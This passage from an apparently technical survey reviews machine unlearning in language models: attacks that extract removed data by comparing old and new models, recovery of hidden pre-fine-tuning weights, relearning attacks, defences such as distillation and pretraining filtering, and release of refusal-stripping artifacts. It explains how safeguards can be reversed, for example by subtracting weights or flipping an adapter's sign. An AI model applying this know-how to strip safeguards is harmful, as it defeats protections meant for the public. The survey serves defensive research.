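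In the first row, a tenth of TOFU is 400 answers, so the new model produced about 2 of them, the old model 28, and the two together 48. The new model's 2 are presumably lucky guesses, since it was never trained on the answers.

Wu and colleagues also simulated a medical model with 1,000 invented patient records, 100 of which it later had to forget. Their attacker knew details such as a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. The attacker extracted 14% of the forgotten records using the old model alone and 21% using the old and new models together.

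#### Why a clean model can still expose data

The retrained model meets Deeb and Roger's definition of complete removal, but that definition covers only the new weights. Someone who also has the old model can see the removed data's influence more easily, because the new model shows what the old one would have predicted without that data.

An attacker with the old model, the remaining data and enough computing power could train such a comparison model without the developer's help. If the developer releases a retrained model, the attacker needs only the old one. The release therefore exposes more of the removed data to people who kept the old model, even though it protects that data from people who have only the new one. Still, for Phi-1.5 on TOFU, more than half of what the two models revealed together could be extracted from the old model alone.

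Comparing the models from before and after removal helps most when the old model has partly memorised a text. With more training, the old model can reproduce more of the data by itself, and the second model adds less. The number of removed texts made little difference. All these models learned the texts by fine-tuning on small collections, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on text that appeared once among trillions of words in pretraining.

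This attack recovers data and provides little evidence about capabilities. Anyone who can run the attack can already use the old model, which still has everything the developer removed. The attack matters when the texts themselves are sensitive, as with medical records. Even the biology papers in the table are ordinary research from WMDP's retain set.

#### Smaller gains after approximate unlearning

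Wu and colleagues repeated the TOFU test on Phi-1.5 with six approximate unlearning methods, all versions of gradient ascent or NPO. The rate for the model before removal was again 7.0%. Using both models, before and after removal, raised the rate only to between 7.3% and 9.0%, compared with 12.0% after exact unlearning.

This does not make approximate unlearning safer. Five of the six methods badly damaged the new model, cutting its score on retained material to about half that of the retrained model. The comparison was less informative for these methods because the new model's predictions differed from the old model's for many reasons unrelated to the removed texts. The sixth method, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, did much less damage and gave the attacker the largest gain.

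### Extraction without knowing how a text begins

*TRACE* (2026) removes the need for the attacker to know how each text starts. It begins with the embedding table, which stores a row of numbers for every token in a language model's vocabulary. In many models, training on a text changes only the rows for tokens that occur in it. Comparing the tables before and after unlearning can therefore reveal the words in the removed texts, though not their order.

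The attack then builds sentences from this list, favouring sequences that are probable under the old model and improbable under the new one. It keeps many different openings at first so that it can reconstruct several texts.

In the main tests, the researchers removed eight texts at a time using approximate methods. For Llama 2 7B, the attack reconstructed 90% to 96% of them exactly on TOFU and news articles. When it ranked sentences only by how well the old model predicted them, it reconstructed 7.5% to 37.5%. With 128 texts removed at once, the full attack still recovered 71% to 74%.

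These figures show how many removed texts appeared among the attack's outputs, but not how many of the outputs were false. An attacker who doesn't know the texts would have to decide which outputs to believe. The old models had also trained on the texts five times, and reconstruction was less successful with less training.

Exact retraining protected the texts much better than NPO did. In a test on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the attack recovered 51% of the removed news texts after NPO and 5% after retraining. Some of that 5% may have come from the old model alone, since the test didn't measure how much of the text that model would produce by itself.

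Wu and colleagues found the opposite, that exact retraining gave the attacker the larger gain. The results probably differ partly because the approximate methods damaged the models to different degrees. *TRACE* chose unlearned checkpoints whose predictions most closely matched those of a retrained model, whereas most of Wu's were nearly ruined. A careful approximate edit also starts from the old model and changes little beyond what it learned from the removed texts, so those texts account for more of the difference between the two models. Models from two separate training runs differ in many small ways, which hide the texts from an attacker who doesn't know how the texts begin.

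The embedding table explains only part of the result, because the attack still recovered 27.5% of the texts after NPO when the attacker had both models' probabilities but neither set of weights. Exact unlearning therefore seems safer against an attacker who knows nothing about the texts, but it gives limited protection against one who knows half of each text.

### Attempts to hide the difference

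Wu and colleagues tried to make the two models harder to compare by adding unrelated texts when they retrained the model. Even adding ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed reduced extraction only slightly. Adding random noise to the training updates worked better, and at high noise levels the two models together revealed little more than the old model alone. But at those levels, the new model had also lost most of what it should have learned from the retained data.

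Noise was somewhat more promising against *TRACE*. It cut the similarity between reconstructed and original texts from 0.88 to 0.41 on a 0-to-1 scale, mainly because the embedding rows of unrelated words changed too. It also weakened the unlearning, lowering perplexity on the removed texts from 20.2 to 16.3. That might be acceptable, but the noise's effect on the model's other abilities wasn't reported.

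Compressing the new model is a poor defence. After 4-bit rounding, the attack on Llama 2 7B still recovered 95% of the news texts. Pruning half the weights lowered the similarity score from 0.96 to 0.64, but it also lowered perplexity on the removed texts from 16.1 to 5.1. Pruning had partly undone the unlearning, so the two models differed less and the attacker had less information to use.

Auditors can use the same comparison to check a removal. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) compares the internal activations of the models before and after removal. It defines residual knowledge as information about the forgotten data that both models contain. Models with more residual knowledge tended to be more vulnerable to known reconstruction attacks. A developer who deletes the old checkpoint to protect the data therefore loses a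 way to test whether the removal worked.

### Calculating a hidden model from its fine-tuned versions

Sometimes the old model was never public, but the developer has released several models fine-tuned from it. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that these can be enough to recover the old model's weights if the fine-tuning used low-rank adapters. Their attack needs only the finished models, not the training data or the separate adapter files.

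Each fine-tuned matrix is the sum of a part that all the models share and a simple difference of its own:

Wᵢ = W + Mᵢ

Here W is the hidden matrix, and Mᵢ is the low-rank change made by adapter i. Mᵢ is the product of a matrix with few columns and a matrix with few rows.

Suppose the hidden matrix has the rows (2, 5), (1, 3) and (4, 4). One fine-tune changes the first row to (6, 1), another changes the second to (0, 9), and a third changes the last to (7, 2). Each of these changes has rank one. For each row, two of the three models still have the original values, so someone who compares the models can recover the hidden matrix by keeping the values that two of them share. Averaging the models would give (3.3, 3.7) for the first row instead of (2, 5). With only the first two models, they would have two candidates for each of the first two rows and could not tell which was original.

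Real adapters change nearly every entry, so a simple vote does not work. Spectral DeTuning instead starts with the average of the models as a guess for W. It finds the best low-rank approximation of the difference between each model and the guess, subtracts it from that model, and averages the results to get a better guess. It repeats this until the guess stops improving. Layers that the adapters left alone need no calculation because they are identical in every model.

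#### Results on image and language models

Horwitz and colleagues tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator whose original weights are public, so they could check the recovered weights against them. They used five adapters from a public marketplace where people share adapters for styles such as pastry or crystals. The recovered weights typically differed from the originals by about a billionth, while the fine-tuned models' weights differed by about 0.0003. Images from the recovered model scored 0.009 against the original's on a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical, compared with 0.51 for the fine-tuned models.

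The typical error is an average on a logarithmic scale, so a few layers that recover badly have little effect on it. Even so, inversion is close to exact for most of the model, and the images suggest that the remaining errors hardly matter.

The attack also worked on Mistral 7B, a language model that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. The attack needed twelve versions trained to follow instructions, or eight trained further on human preferences. The recovered models wrote answers very similar to those of the model before fine-tuning.

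Horwitz and colleagues compared weights and ordinary outputs to show that they had recovered the weights. They didn't remove a particular capability and test whether it came back, but weights this close to the originals should restore any capability that the fine-tuning suppressed. The danger to hidden models was still hypothetical when they wrote, because they knew of no developer that had released several versions of a model aligned with low-rank adapters.

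#### When the calculation fails

The number of models the attack needs depends on how complicated the changes are. In tests on an image classifier, raising the adapters' rank from 8 to 32 increased the average error by a factor of about a thousand to several hundred thousand. At the worst setting, the recovered weights were hardly closer to the originals than those of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

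The models must also share the same hidden original. Horwitz and colleagues mixed in an adapted model based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that an attacker can easily spot it, because its difference from the others is not low-rank. They didn't try the attack on models whose developers had fine-tuned every weight. Those changes needn't be low-rank, so the method has no simple pattern to separate from the shared part.

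The order of the edits also affects which model the attack recovers. If a developer removes a capability with a change U and then makes several specialised versions of the result, each version has the weights W + U + Mᵢ. The shared part is W + U, so the attack recovers the model without the capability. If the developer instead makes a separate removal adapter for each version, the shared part is W, and the attack can recover the model with the capability intact.

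#### A defence that hides part of the shared weights

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence in 2024. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested one for companies that put proprietary models on phones. The defence moves the strongest components of the original weights into the adapters, then stores in secure hardware the part of each adapter needed to restore them. The model works as before with the stored parts, but Stable Diffusion produces meaningless images without them.

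Ahn and colleagues ran Spectral DeTuning against this scheme and two simpler ones, one using a random key and the other a key made from the adapter alone. The attack defeated both simpler schemes, which is independent confirmation that it works. The full scheme kept the error high however many adapters the attacker collected. The likely reason, as with W + U, is that the simpler schemes leave the whole original in the part that the models share, whereas the full scheme takes some of it out.

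The protection is weaker against retraining. The locked model scored 0.118 on how well images match their descriptions, compared with 0.267 for the original. Fine-tuning on 100,000 images raised the locked model's score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. The defence also makes the public weights useless without a key, so it can't protect a model that a developer wants everyone to be able to run.

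## Experiments on making removal harder to reverse

Retraining, rounding and steering all restore knowledge by using what unlearning left in the weights. Researchers have tried to leave less behind by rebuilding the network, moving its weights further from their original values, changing parts that later training rarely restores, or keeping the material out of the training data.

### Training a new network on the old one's outputs

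Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher has unlearned a subject, its outputs should contain little about it, so a student that starts from random weights has little to learn it from.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether perfect outputs are enough to make a removal last. They trained small models in two settings. In one, a model learned English and Korean and then had to lose its Korean. In the other, a model had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For each setting, they also trained an "oracle" model that never saw the unwanted material.

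They then trained two students to copy the oracle. One started as the original model, which had the unwanted skill, and the other started with random weights. Both ended up with outputs almost identical to the oracle's. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the unwanted material, the student that started as the original model relearned the skill much faster. The random student took about as long as the oracle. Two models can therefore behave alike but differ greatly in how easily they regain a skill, and testing only their outputs would not reveal the difference.

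A developer who wants to remove a skill has no oracle to copy, so the researchers next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They made these with GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next word on the forget set. In each case, the random student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and sometimes nearly as well as the oracle. The weakest result came from RMU in the arithmetic setting, where the teacher's poor outputs limited the student. That teacher still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems and only 62% of the wanted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt teacher.

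#### Starting from a damaged copy

Training a student from scratch is expensive. UNDO, which stands for "unlearn, noise, distill on outputs", instead starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random weights

If an unlearned weight is 5 and the random one is 2, then with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 the student's weight starts at 0.4 × 5 + 0.06 × 2 = 2.12. Setting α to 0 leaves the unlearned model unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 gives a fresh network. The student then trains on the teacher's outputs until it has regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills to be kept, or has made one pass through the pretraining data.

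More damage made the removal last longer but required more training to repair. In the language setting, an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computing power that such retraining would need, and the researchers labeled only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The saving applies to a developer who already has a finished model, because the distillation comes on top of the original training.

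Shrinking the weights mattered more than adding random numbers, and the method also worked with no random numbers added (β = 0). In that case, dividing every weight by 1 − α exactly reverses the damage and restores the unlearned model. The protection must therefore depend on the training that follows, in which the shrunken network learns from the teacher's outputs.

The small experiments also tested two rival methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model so that small changes to its weights have little effect on the result, and RepNoise pushes activations on unwanted text towards noise. Both lost much of their protection after 500 steps of relearning, more than UNDO did.

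The results on WMDP were less clear. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B with α = 0.25 and no noise, and tried seven kinds of relearning attack. UNDO slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity, whether the teacher was made with MaxEnt or RMU. But it lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some rival methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. The researchers attribute this to too little distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original pretraining. That is plausible, but so far UNDO has shown a clear advantage only in models with about 100 million parameters.

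### Moving the weights further away

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, looked for signs in the weights that a removal will last. They had image classifiers unlearn particular training pictures. Afterward, the classifiers got about 50% of those pictures right, the same as a model retrained without them. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on only the retained pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% in the unlearned models but stayed at 50% in the retrained one. The fine-tuning couldn't have taught the forgotten pictures, so the unlearned models must still have stored something about them. Accuracy recovered in this way with a wide variety of unlearning methods.

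Two measurements predicted how well a model would resist having the removal reversed. The first is the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights. If the original weights are (5, 2) and the unlearned ones are (2, 6), the distance is 5. The second, linear mode connectivity, is whether models on the line between those two points also work well. If a model with the weights halfway between them, (3.5, 4), works about as well as both ends, fine-tuning may be able to move the weights back along the line. If the halfway model works badly, there is a barrier between the original and unlearned models.

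This agrees with the earlier results on rounding, which cancelled small edits most easily. But distance alone can't protect a model. Someone could reorder a network's neurons, along with all their connections, which would move the weights a long way without changing what the network computes or how fast it relearns. A model halfway between the original and reordered weights would probably work badly too. A developer who relied on these measurements to certify a removal could therefore be misled, although they may work well for comparing ordinary unlearning methods. Siddiqui and colleagues used them to design new methods, which resisted relearning better than earlier ones in the same kind of classifier.

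*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) also changes the weights, repeatedly mixing them with random ones during unlearning. If each round kept 90% of a weight's value, about 12% of the original would remain after 20 rounds. This resembles UNDO's noise step, but the newer method adds the randomness gradually and is meant to preserve the wanted abilities throughout the process.

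### Changing directions that relearning rarely restores

Relearning restores activations mostly along their main directions, which are also the ones that unlearning changes most. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* derives an approximate formula for how much of the change along any one direction comes back:

share restored ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance of the forget-set activations along the direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. If cσ² is 0.1 for a main direction, 30 steps of relearning restore 95% of the change. In a minor direction where the activations spread a tenth as far, σ² is a hundred times smaller, so 30 steps restore only 3%, and restoring 95% takes 3,000 steps.

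The derivation assumes that activations respond in proportion to changes in the weights, which is reasonable only for small changes. It predicts a delay rather than a permanent loss. The paper also argues that minor directions hold details specific to individual texts, so training on some of the forgotten facts does not consistently push towards the old values for the others.

Minor component unlearning (MCU) applies this by removing the average activation and the main directions before calculating the unlearning loss. The researchers combined it with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers towards right angles with their old values. They also used CIR, an earlier method that filters common patterns out of the weight updates. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on facts held out from the relearning data. The last column is the MMLU score after unlearning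 the cybersecurity material.

| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 61.8 |
| With MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 | 60.4 |
| With CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| With CIR and SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 65.3 |
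| With CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.7 |

MCU did little by itself. CIR produced most of the improvement, and adding MCU to it produced a smaller further improvement. Adding SAM to CIR worked better than adding MCU on cybersecurity, but MCU worked better on biology and on a third dataset, which covered historical dates.

Still, the main directions seem to matter. When the researchers subtracted the same number of middling or random directions instead, accuracy on cybersecurity after relearning was 36.9% and 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. MCU also kept its advantage when they compared models that had initially forgotten equally well. The held-out tests contained only about 40 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, so differences of a few points could easily be noise.

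The researchers also tried an attack designed against their method, which trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. They describe it as stronger than ordinary relearning, but with CIR and MCU it raised accuracy on cybersecurity only to 28.7%, less than ordinary relearning did. They left rounding and adversarial prompts to future work.

### Never learning the material

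A model trained without a subject has no suppressed knowledge of it to recover, so the developer tries to make teaching the model that subject as slow and expensive as possible.

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. They first searched every document for terms on a list and kept any that contained fewer than two of them. One version of the filter removed all the rest, about 8% of pretraining documents, while another used a small language model to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

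The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still knew much less about the subject than the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

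This resistance is impressive compared with earlier safeguards, but testing it is cheap. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which the forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates cost about $200. The researchers agree that anyone who can run such an attack could run it for longer. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. That obstacle disappears if someone publishes the removed documents, and the researchers chose not to release theirs.

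#### When the prompt contains the information

Filtering can't stop a model from using information that a user gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that were hard to answer from memory but easy for someone with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Barez and colleagues point to the same limit for models that can search online.

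Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models fail even when given the abstract, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no model, with either safeguard or both, withstood an attack that first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. A person who already has the right document may gain little from a model that can only repeat what it says, though a more capable model could do more with it.

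A closed model that can use documents it is given without retaining their contents can be useful, because the company could give only approved users access to a library of sensitive documents.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. In earlier experiments, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into bad behaviour, even after safety training. The researchers suggest that a model can learn toxicity or compliance without precise facts, whereas technical knowledge comes from a small share of documents. They also trained models on false information about biological threats, but this did not clearly work better than filtering.

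#### Filtering words instead of documents

When a harmless document contains a few sentences about an unwanted subject, filtering whole documents either keeps those sentences or discards the rest with them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They replaced each medical token with a placeholder that the model never learned to predict.

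Token filtering left the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine.

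Restoring the 1.8-billion-parameter model's medical predictions to the level of an unfiltered model took 13 times as much fine-tuning text after token filtering as after the unlearning method RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Filtering's advantage over unlearning therefore depends heavily on how thorough the filter is.

Token filtering also did not make it harder to teach a model to refuse medical questions, as it might have if the model could no longer recognise them. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. It apparently learned to decline unfamiliar subjects. The model trained on filtered documents did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

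#### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined document filtering with gradient ascent. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they applied one gradient ascent step that made their models worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter had removed. Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here the ordinary training between these steps could repair much of the damage.

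The table shows how many tokens of medical papers the models needed before they could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The RMU model was also trained on filtered data. The last two columns show the change in error compared with the unfiltered model, on general text and on the correct answers to biology questions.

| Method | Tokens to recover, 113 million parameters | Tokens to recover, 1.03 billion parameters | General error, larger model | Biology error, larger model |
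|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering and RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| DETER | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | +0.01 | +0.59 |

Reversing DETER took about three times as much retraining as reversing document filtering in the smallest model and 20 times as much in the largest. If this trend continues, DETER would be more useful for the large models that people worry about. It did moderate damage to performance on biology, while the error on medical questions rose by 4.09.

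However, the larger model still needed very little retraining. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion it was pretrained on. Predicting medical papers well is also easier than acquiring medical knowledge, since part of the task is matching their style. In a longer attack, DETER continued to outperform document filtering on medical questions, but by the end it was no better than token filtering.

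Starting the suppression later in pretraining made medicine harder to relearn, but in larger models an early start did less harm to other abilities. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that early on, a model hasn't separated medicine from related subjects, so gradient ascent damages what they share. In the model with 521 million parameters, suppression from the very beginning gave about 85% as much resistance to relearning as a late start.

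Developers of biological models already use filtering. The developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from its training data. Other researchers later improved some of the missing abilities by fine-tuning the model on such genomes, but nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) addresses this gap by training protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering and measuring how much computing power it takes to recover the lost abilities.

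### Why claims of durability often fail

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that unlearns hazardous knowledge and then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The paper describes tests against 28 attacks and reports resistance for up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues later repeated some of the tests on the published model in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024).

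They used the same code and settings but ran each of three attacks five times with different random seeds. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 45%. With its best seed, each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the score before unlearning. The RepNoise code always presented the training examples in the same order, and shuffling them was sometimes enough to defeat that defence too.

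Other small changes to the attacks and tests also affected the results. Attacks broke both defences more reliably when run with standard fine-tuning software than with the developers' own. TAR seemed to work partly by causing huge weight updates at the start of an attack, which wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. Attacks that avoided these updates succeeded consistently. A model protected by an early version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology questions in the usual format, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues presented them as a chat and read the full answers.

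The developers fixed that last weakness in a second version, but the new model often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the model without TAR. The original evaluation had missed much of this damage.

Qi and colleagues recommend that claims about such defences be more like the ratings for safes, and don't conclude that the defences are useless. A safe's rating may certify that it withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim about a model would specify the attacks, how long they ran and what the attacker was trying to recover.

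Later experiments meet some of these objections. Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate that recovered each model fastest, as did Glarou and Jaggi, and Lee and colleagues reported the most successful of several attacks. *Deep Ignorance* averages four fine-tuning runs per model, but all at the same learning rate, and acknowledges that other attacks would probably recover more. *TamperTest*, a testing framework from 2026, measures a model throughout fine-tuning to detect knowledge that returns midway and disappears again as the model deteriorates.

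Even better fine-tuning tests cover only one way to restore a removed capability. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own computers can change its prompts or activations far more easily than its weights.

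## Modified models in circulation and the release of removal artifacts

People who modify models on their own computers often publish the results, most visibly on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share and download models. In July 2026, it hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. The figure comes from *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer.

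Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000 abliterated models at the end of May, up from about 600 in 2024. The May and July counts can't be used to estimate how fast the number is rising, because the July count also included other labels. The tenfold rise since 2024 is clearer, though the site has probably grown a lot too. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that a security scan in November covered 3,273,389 public models, so only roughly one in 500 carried one of these labels.

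Removing refusals used to take time and expertise, but WNYC says it can now take as little as a few minutes. In late April, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of models with their refusals removed. Anyone can download thousands of these models from a public website, although one of the members, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that some of this software was available on "kind of the black market".

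Newer models don't reliably resist having their refusals removed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases in five pairs of open-weight models. After the same removal procedure, some newer models kept many more refusals than their predecessors, while others kept about as many or fewer. The result depended on the pair, the method and the effort, so a recent release date is weak evidence that a model's refusals will survive removal attempts.

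### What the platform allows

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, a model without refusals wasn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes.

In early October, the company took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose creator had advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Similarly advertised models from other creators stayed up, and the company did not respond when asked why it had removed only one. If its rule depends on the advertised purpose, it doesn't seem to apply the rule consistently. Creators could also easily satisfy such a rule by changing a model's description. The creator of the deleted model still offered another version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it.

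Casper and colleagues note that platforms of this size struggle to find the models that break their policies. They suggest better tools for testing thousands of models and for identifying which model another was derived from. Full-strength weight orthogonalisation also leaves a direction that no layer writes along, and a platform could in principle scan uploads for it. Such a scan would miss partial edits and models that lost their refusals through fine-tuning, and it wouldn't distinguish a researcher's upload from a criminal's.

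### What the counts cannot show

The number of uploads doesn't measure use. A popular model may appear several times in different compressed formats, while another may have no users. Download figures are only slightly better, because they don't show who downloaded a file or why.

The labels are also unreliable, because the creators choose them. In Han and Takahashi's tests, one such model was nearly as safe as its aligned relative and another was safer, though the system prompt may partly explain this. Two of the "uncensored" models that Faisal describes contained a hidden program for taking over the user's computer. Other models may have lost their refusals without being labeled, so the count could be too high or too low.

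A model that has really lost its refusals may still be worse at the task someone wants it for. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, warns that such models can perform measurably worse than the originals.

Evidence about harm has to come from other sources. Stokel-Walker cites tests by the AI company Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. The first result measures an ability GLM-5.3 had at release, and the second measures compliance. Together they make misuse plausible, but they don't show that an attack has happened. The evidence is stronger for image generators. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic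 child sexual abuse material.

These uploads also provide no evidence that anyone has reversed a capability removal, because their creators removed a safeguard and left the model's knowledge unchanged. If someone restored a model's knowledge of a subject that its developer had made it unlearn, the upload could not be identified from the labels in these counts and might look like any other fine-tuned model.

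### Two plans for releasing refusal artifacts

Kasliwal and colleagues strengthen a model's refusals by adding a weight difference to a small part of the model. They plan to release their training code, tests and strengthened checkpoints, but to give the weight differences, and the masks that mark which components to edit, only to vetted applicants. They would restrict these files because someone might be able to subtract a weight difference to suppress refusals, though this risk is untested.

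This plan doesn't protect what it is meant to, because the original models are versions of Llama and Gemma that people can already download. Subtracting an original model's weights from those of its strengthened checkpoint gives the difference, as with any task vector.

Suppose the original model has the weights (5, 2, 7, 1) and the strengthened model has (5, 2, 8, 1). Subtracting the original from the strengthened model gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which is the secret difference at the strength the developers used. The position of the 1 also shows which weight they selected. In a real model, rounding may hide some of the smallest changes, but each selected component covers thousands of weights, so most of the mask should still be visible.

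Elsewhere in the same appendix, Kasliwal and colleagues count this visibility as a benefit. They write that auditors can tell from the released files which components changed and by how much, and they recommend documenting the mask and the strength with each release. An attacker would do the same subtraction as an auditor, so the researchers can't make it possible for auditors without also making it possible for attackers.

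They could restrict the strengthened checkpoints as well, but then the public would lose the safer models. Publishing the differences seems more sensible. Kasliwal and colleagues argue that these files would save an attacker much of the computing power needed for full fine-tuning, but an attacker would choose the easiest method available, and removing refusals from the public originals already takes minutes. The compliant copy, which they trained to comply with harmful requests, is a better candidate for secrecy. Their release plan doesn't mention it, and nobody can calculate it from the difference alone.

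Han and Takahashi plan to publish the code and tests for their Safety Direction Adapter if their paper is accepted, but to release the adapters in stages, with a misuse review. They want people to treat the direction files as controlled objects. They warn that someone could apply a leaked adapter with the opposite sign or stack several adapters without authorisation. They acknowledge that no release policy can make such edits impossible once a model's weights are public.

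Once the code is available, the planned misuse review will mainly delay people who would rather download a file than run a script. The directions come from public models and benchmarks, and calculating them for a small model takes a minute or two. Some of the people delayed will be intended users, such as companies that want to repair a fine-tuned model but can't afford to retrain it.

A controlled release can also guarantee where a file came from. An adapter consists of two matrices multiplied together, so someone could reverse its effect by flipping the sign of every number in one of them, without changing the file's name or size. A company that installed the reversed file would weaken the refusals it meant to strengthen. Han and Takahashi plan to provide checksums, short codes that change if a file changes, for the original models' weights where needed. Publishing checksums for the adapters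 too would take almost no effort. For high-risk uses, they also recommend testing a model with and without the adapter, which should catch a reversed file.

### How WMDP's forget data are shared

The forget sets for the WMDP benchmark contain text on hazardous subjects, so deciding whether to release them is harder. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped produce the biology set, has distributed it through a request form. Applicants give their names, institutions and collaborators, and agree not to share the texts without explicit permission. Academic researchers also name the person who leads their research. People with no institution can apply, and SecureBio invites applicants to email if they haven't received the data within 24 hours, so the check may be fairly light.

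The benchmark's public Hugging Face page, *WMDP Benchmark*, also lists a biology forget set of about 24,500 entries and a cybersecurity set of about 1,000. The page belongs to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which helped create the benchmark. The files may not be available to everyone, because Hugging Face lets owners attach conditions to downloads. The same page lists three models unlearned with RMU, made from Zephyr, Mixtral and Yi.

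Publishing those three models adds little danger, since people could already download the originals with their knowledge intact. Releasing the forget texts is riskier, because people can use them to teach the knowledge to models that never had it. Controlling the texts more tightly than the unlearned models is therefore sensible, even if the check on applicants is modest.

### A drug-discovery model run in reverse

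The best-known example of someone reversing a protective AI tool comes from chemistry. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe a drug-discovery model that searched for molecules with low toxicity. When researchers changed the objective from minimising toxicity to maximising it, the model listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours, including both known agents and new ones.

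A harmless version would be a program that invents recipes and scores them by

score = predicted taste − predicted saltiness

Changing the minus to a plus makes the program look for salty recipes instead. The program must predict saltiness to avoid it, and that prediction is equally useful for finding it. Similarly, the same numbers in a steering vector or a toxicity task vector can push a model either way.

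The case is a weaker precedent for capability removal because the researchers gave the drug-discovery model's existing ability a new goal, rather than restoring an ability that had been removed. Many removal tools, such as directional ablation and RMU, also have no plus or minus sign that someone could usefully flip.

A developer can withhold the forget set and the task vector without making an unlearned language model less useful, because people don't need those files to use it. By contrast, a model that designs safe medicines needs its toxicity predictor every time it runs, so withholding the predictor would disable the tool.

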